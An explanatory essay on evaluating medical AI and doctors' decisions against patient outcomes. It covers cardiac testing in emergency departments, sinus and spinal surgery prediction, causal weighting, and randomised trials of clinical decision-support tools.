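Over-testing is easier to establish than under-testing, because the tested patients have results. In the lowest group, about one test in 90 led to treatment. Doctors may have ordered those tests for reasons that were not in the model's data, but if those reasons had been good, the tests would have found more blockages.

The researchers then calculated what the tests cost per year of life gained, using an estimate from clinical trials that prompt treatment reduces the harm of a blockage by a quarter. At a common American limit of $150,000 per year, 62% of the tests were not worth their cost. The average over all tests was $89,714, which is below the limit, so looking only at the average would have hidden the problem.

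This reference still depends partly on a doctor's decision, because a test counts as positive if the cardiologist treated the patient. Some cardiologists may insert stents that patients don't need. But that would make the tests look more useful than they were, so over-testing would be underestimated.

### High-risk patients whom nobody tested

Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at the 30 days after untested patients' visits and counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and late diagnoses of a blockage with damage to the heart. Widely used guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%.

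Among all untested patients the rate was 1.1%, so testing everybody would make no sense. But when the researchers divided patients more finely, into ten risk groups, the rate was 15.6% in the highest group and 6.8% in the next. These two groups made up only 0.9% of the untested patients. The true rates may be higher because, apart from deaths, the researchers saw only events that brought patients back to the same hospital system.

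Doctors do not seem to have left high-risk patients untested because they thought them too frail for a stent. The researchers had already excluded patients with a recorded reason against treatment, whose average age was 68.5. The high-risk untested patients who remained were 58.5 on average, close to the 57.8 of the tested patients. The researchers then looked only at patients who had not had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order for anybody they suspect of heart trouble, however frail. The doctors of these patients do not seem to have suspected a blockage, yet in the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% had an event within 30 days, more than twice the guideline threshold.

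However, these figures don't prove that a test would have helped, because they count deaths from any cause, including those a stent could not have prevented.

### Shifts that tested more

Emergency department staff tested more patients on some shifts than on others, possibly because triage nurses differ in what they notice and pass on to the doctor. The shift a patient gets is largely a matter of chance after accounting for the hour, weekday and season, much like which radiologist reads an X-ray. Patients on different shifts were also similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

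On average, arriving during a shift when doctors tested more made no detectable difference to a patient's health. Among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the one-year death rate was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least. Among patients with almost no predicted risk, the estimated death rate was slightly higher with more testing, which may be due to chance or to the dangers of the tests.

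The direction of the main result is credible, but the estimated effect is probably too large. The researchers estimate that 32.3% of the highest-risk patients were tested in the quarter of shifts with the most testing, and 5.8% in the quarter with the least. If the 2.6 points refer to roughly the same shifts, 26.5 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.6 deaths. At a yield of 43%, about 11 of those tests would have led to treatment, so treatment would have saved nearly one in four of the patients who received it. If treatment reduces the harm by only a quarter, as the cost calculation assumes, over 90% of these patients would have had to die within a year without it. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a much smaller benefit.

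Estimates of under-testing are correspondingly uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the tests doctors should do but don't equal between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number they now perform. At the lower figure, a hospital that now does 100 tests should drop 62 and add 16. It would then do just over half as many tests as before, but 29% of them would go to patients whom doctors currently leave untested.

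The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Of the tests performed, 52.6% were not worth their cost, and the number of missing tests was at least 17.9% of the number performed. These records had no ECGs or shift times, so the researchers couldn't repeat their strongest checks.

### What the doctors weighed wrongly

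To find out why doctors made these mistakes, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared simple and complicated versions of the risk model. The version that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors gave fairly sensible weights to the facts they used, but they seem to have neglected many others that each matter only a little.

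Chest pain raises the risk of a blockage, but patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. More generally, doctors gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer present this as suggestive, since the facts in the records may be connected with others that only the doctor saw.

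An AI trained to predict these doctors' decisions would also learn to put too much weight on chest pain. Making the AI recommend fewer tests overall could not fix the problem. Compared with the shifts that tested most, the shifts that tested least tested a smaller share of the lowest-risk patients (0.4% compared with 3.0%), but their testing rate for the highest-risk patients was lower by a similar proportion (5.8% compared with 32.3%).

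### Sinus surgery and the patients without a score

A doctor can look up whether a test found a blockage, but whether an operation was worthwhile depends on how the patient would have felt without it, which nobody can observe.

Chowdhury, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis*, tried to predict who benefits from surgery for long-lasting sinus inflammation. Patients answered 22 questions about their symptoms before the operation and six months afterwards. Each set of answers gave a score from 0 to 110, where higher is worse. The researchers counted surgery as a success if the score fell by at least 8.9 points, the smallest change that patients usually notice.

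They tested their models on 105 patients, 85 of whom had improved by that much. Always predicting success would have been right 81% of the time, while their preferred model, a small neural network, was right about 85%. It identified nine of the 20 patients who did not improve enough and wrongly predicted failure for five who did.

Six sinus surgeons then made predictions for 30 of these patients from the same table of facts. Their average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 80% for the model. Since 23 of the 30 had improved, always predicting success would have scored 76.7%, one patient fewer than the model. The model was better at identifying the seven patients who did not improve. It found four, while each surgeon found between one and three, and a majority vote of the surgeons found only one. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the surgeons tended to make the same mistakes, so voting did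 not cancel them out. GPT-5 also found four of the seven, but wrongly predicted failure for 10 of the 23 patients who improved.

The reference doesn't depend on any surgeon's opinion of the case, but it covers only patients whom a surgeon had already chosen to operate on. The researchers left out about 275 people in the original studies who were treated without surgery. The model was therefore not trained on the kind of patient surgeons usually turn away, yet a clinic that used it to decide whom to refer for surgery would be applying it to such patients.

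A good result also doesn't show that the operation caused it. A patient whose score fell by 12 points might have improved as much with sprays and tablets. Another, whose score fell by three points, might have become much worse without surgery. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the second patient as someone who would not be recommended surgery, although surgery may have been the right choice.

The score before surgery was by far the strongest predictor, partly because a patient who starts at 8 points can't improve by 8.9. People also tend to have surgery when their symptoms are at their worst, and unusually bad symptoms often ease by themselves. A model can therefore predict improvement well from a high starting score without estimating how much of that improvement the surgery caused.

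### Estimating the result of the other treatment

Researchers can try to estimate the missing result from similar patients who had the other treatment. Tamo, Chouhan and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning for Surgical Interventions*, did this for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae together. They compared operating from the front with operating from the back in 1,017 patients, and surgery with no surgery in 368 adolescents with a curved spine. (The paper's description of the data says that all 368 had surgery, so it is unclear who the comparison patients were.)

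Their method first trains a model to predict each patient's result under either treatment. It then compares what happened with what the model predicts for the treatment the patient did not have:

$$D_i = Y_i - \hat\mu_0(X_i)$$

Here *Y*ᵢ is the actual result for patient *i*, who had surgery from the back, and the other term is the predicted result of surgery from the front for someone with the recorded characteristics *X*ᵢ. If the patient had one complication and the model predicts 1.4 for surgery from the front, the estimated effect of choosing the back is −0.4 complications. A second model learns how the effect varies between kinds of patient, so it can estimate the effect for a new patient.

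Surgeons don't choose treatments at random, so the method also gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. If such a patient had a 20% chance of getting the treatment they got, they count as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. An invented example with 200 adolescents shows why this matters:

| Curve | Treatment | Patients | Good results | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
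| Mild | Surgery | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| Mild | No surgery | 80 | 64 | 1.25 |
| Severe | Surgery | 80 | 48 | 1.25 |
| Severe | No surgery | 20 | 8 | 5 |

Surgery raises the share of good results from 80% to 90% for mild curves and from 40% to 60% for severe ones. But a simple count gives 66% good results with surgery and 72% without, because surgeons operated mostly on the severe cases. With the weights, the figures become 75% and 60%. The difference of 15 points is the correct average benefit for a group that is half mild and half severe.

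The correction works only if the records include the severity of the curve. If the surgeon could see it but nobody wrote it down, every patient would seem to have had a 50% chance of surgery and all the weights would be equal. Surgery would again look six points worse than no surgery, and an AI that rightly recommended it would look dangerous. The heart attack study had a similar problem with ECGs, which doctors had used and the model had not.

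Tamo and colleagues explicitly assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of treatment and the result. They acknowledge that surgeons' experience and judgement could violate this assumption. Each kind of patient must also have had some chance of getting either treatment. If surgeons always operate from the back on a certain group, the data contain no similar patients who had the other treatment.

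The researchers' check of the estimates can't detect bias from unrecorded differences between patients. They matched each patient with the most similar patient who had the other treatment, and used the difference between the two results as the answer key for the true effect. If surgeons avoided one approach in frail patients and frailty was not recorded, the matched pairs would differ in frailty too, and the estimate and the answer key would share an error. By this measure, their method had an average error of 0.2778 and a rival had 0.2783, which is no real difference.

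Replacing each patient's estimated chance of a treatment with a flat 50% barely changed the error either. Tamo and colleagues think this is because the choice between front and back was not very one-sided. Another possible explanation is that the records leave out important reasons for the surgeons' choices.

### Turning surgeons' differences into a comparison

Surgeons' stable habits distort an answer key, but they can also help fill this gap. Suppose surgeons A and B work on alternate days and patients see whoever is on duty. A operates more readily than B, so some patients have an operation only because they came on A's day. An AI has read all the records and recommended surgery for half of each surgeon's patients, but neither surgeon saw its advice.

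| AI's advice | Patients per surgeon | Operations, A and B | Good results, A and B | Effect of each extra operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 50 | 38 and 28 | 35 and 30 | +50 points |
| No surgery | 50 | 22 and 12 | 35 and 36 | −10 points |

Where the AI recommended surgery, A's 10 extra operations came with five more good results. Where it advised against surgery, A's 10 extra operations came with one fewer good result. The AI has therefore separated patients who gain from an extra operation from those who don't, and the evaluator didn't need to decide which surgeon was right. Measuring its agreement with the surgeons would have shown much less, because it agreed with each of them in 66 cases out of 100.

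With only 100 patients per surgeon, these differences could easily be due to chance. Even the overall gap, 70 good results against 66, has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With 5,000 patients per surgeon, the margin would be about two points.

The comparison also requires A and B to be equally good at operating and at looking after patients. If A is more skilled, some of the extra good results come from that skill rather than from the extra operations. The comparison also covers only patients on whom one surgeon would operate and the other would not. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out the same limit in their own comparison, which provides no information about patients whom no shift would test.

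### Problems with outcomes

A good decision can turn out badly. In the spinal example, surgery is right for every patient, but a quarter of them would have a poor result after it. A panel of doctors can at least give an opinion on who was right about a single patient, while outcomes can show this only across a group of patients, which has to be large when bad results are rare.

Studies that wait for results lose track of some patients. Chowdhury and colleagues could use only 524 of the 870 people who had surgery in the sinus studies, mostly because the others had no score at six months. Of those 524, 81% improved. The figure for all 870 would be 88% if everyone else had improved and 49% if no one else had. The researchers also cite earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of patients don't clearly benefit, about twice the share in their own data. The patients who stayed in touch may have done better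 than those who didn't, or these specialist centres may get better results than others.

Outcome measures can be biased. In the heart attack study, doctors were more likely to discover heart problems in tested patients because those patients were in hospital for the test. The researchers therefore ignored diagnoses from the first month when they compared shifts, though they could still count deaths. Self-reported symptoms, such as the pain reports used with knee X-rays, have other weaknesses.

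An AI can learn something unfair even from an accurately measured outcome. Household income helped predict improvement after sinus surgery, perhaps because poorer patients had less access to medicines or follow-up care. A model that uses income might advise against surgery for poor patients who would do well with better aftercare.

Outcomes can show what a treatment did, but someone still has to decide how much each result is worth, and patients also differ in what they want. The sinus score adds up 22 answers, so better sleep can cancel out a worse sense of smell, which a cook may not accept. The threshold of 8.9 points also leaves out what the patient went through to reach it, and a person who dreads anaesthetics may want a much larger improvement before agreeing to surgery.

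### When a randomised trial is needed

If the records don't include doctors' reasons for a choice, and similar patients did not end up with different doctors by chance, the evaluator has to randomise to create the comparison. A trial is also needed to find out how AI advice affects patients, because it affects them only through doctors, who may ignore it or follow it when it is wrong.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, showed how much the quality of an AI's advice can differ from the quality of the decisions doctors make after seeing it. They found that an AI's recommendations for 6,928 past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, were better than the doctors' decisions overall but worse in complex cases. In an experiment on six complex decisions, doctors who saw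 the AI's recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the AI would have led them to the best treatment only 31.8% of the time.

The trial of AI Consult in Kenya compared doctors' ratings with what happened to patients. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues found fewer errors with the tool, based mainly on reviewers' opinions of the records. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a later version of the tool. They followed about 9,300 patients for 14 days in 2025.

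Expert reviewers again preferred the care given with AI. The odds that they rated the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the result's direction, probably because the groups were unevenly split across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group.

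So the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Only 2% of treatments fail, and most of these patients recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can't prevent many failures. The clinical officers also often disregarded the tool. The experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and found 92% of them safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% partly. Even this outcome depended on doctors' judgement, because an expert panel decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

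Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinical officer credits the tool with helping her notice an abnormal sound in an infant's heart, which she said she "would have missed on any other day." A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If the officer had sent the child home, nothing might have gone wrong for months, and a trial like this one would have recorded a success. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital stays.

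Trials in sicker patients have a better chance of finding an effect. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomised 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 stroke patients. Half of the hospitals received a system that analyses brain scans with AI, classifies the cause of the stroke and recommends treatment. Within three months, 2.9% of their patients had another stroke, had a heart attack or died from such causes, compared with 3.9% at the other hospitals. The benefit lasted for a year. Total deaths did not differ significantly, and neither did disability, which may matter more to patients who care most about living independently.

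Doctors in those hospitals followed recommended practice only slightly more often, 91.4% of the time compared with 89.8%. If the reference had been how often doctors followed guidelines, the system would have seemed to make little difference. But the trial tested the AI as part of a package. The BMJ Group notes that doctors in the AI hospitals received training and that differences in later outpatient care may have affected the results, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from the AI.

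Trial evidence on AI for heart attacks is mixed. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) summarises an Australian trial in 12 hospitals, in which AI advice led to more evidence-based treatment but did not reduce heart attacks, cardiovascular deaths or unplanned returns to hospital within six months. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), the patients had raised levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Doctors therefore already had reason to suspect heart trouble, so the trial did not test whether AI can help the unsuspected patients Mullainathan and Obermeyer worried about.

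*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes another trial that came closer. It randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients to two groups, and in one of them an AI read each patient's ECG and warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most of the reduction was among patients whose ECGs the AI had classed as high risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. But all the patients in this trial had an ECG, and many of the untested patients in the American study did not.

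Trials could be much smaller if researchers randomised only the cases where the AI and the doctor disagree, since advice that matches the doctor's plan changes little. Suppose they disagree about one patient in ten, 20% of patients have a bad result, and following the AI would prevent five bad results per 100 disagreements. Across all patients, the benefit would be only half a percentage point, and a trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial limited to disagreements would need about 1,000 in each group, and researchers could find them by screening about 20,000 patients.

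In an emergency department, the doctor would first record whether to test the patient. If the doctor chose not to and the AI rated the patient as high risk, a computer would decide at random whether to show the doctor a warning. Some doctors would ignore the warning, so the trial would need more patients than this calculation suggests. The trial would also miss patients whom the doctor and the AI both wrongly considered safe, so researchers would have to follow up a sample of the patients both considered safe.
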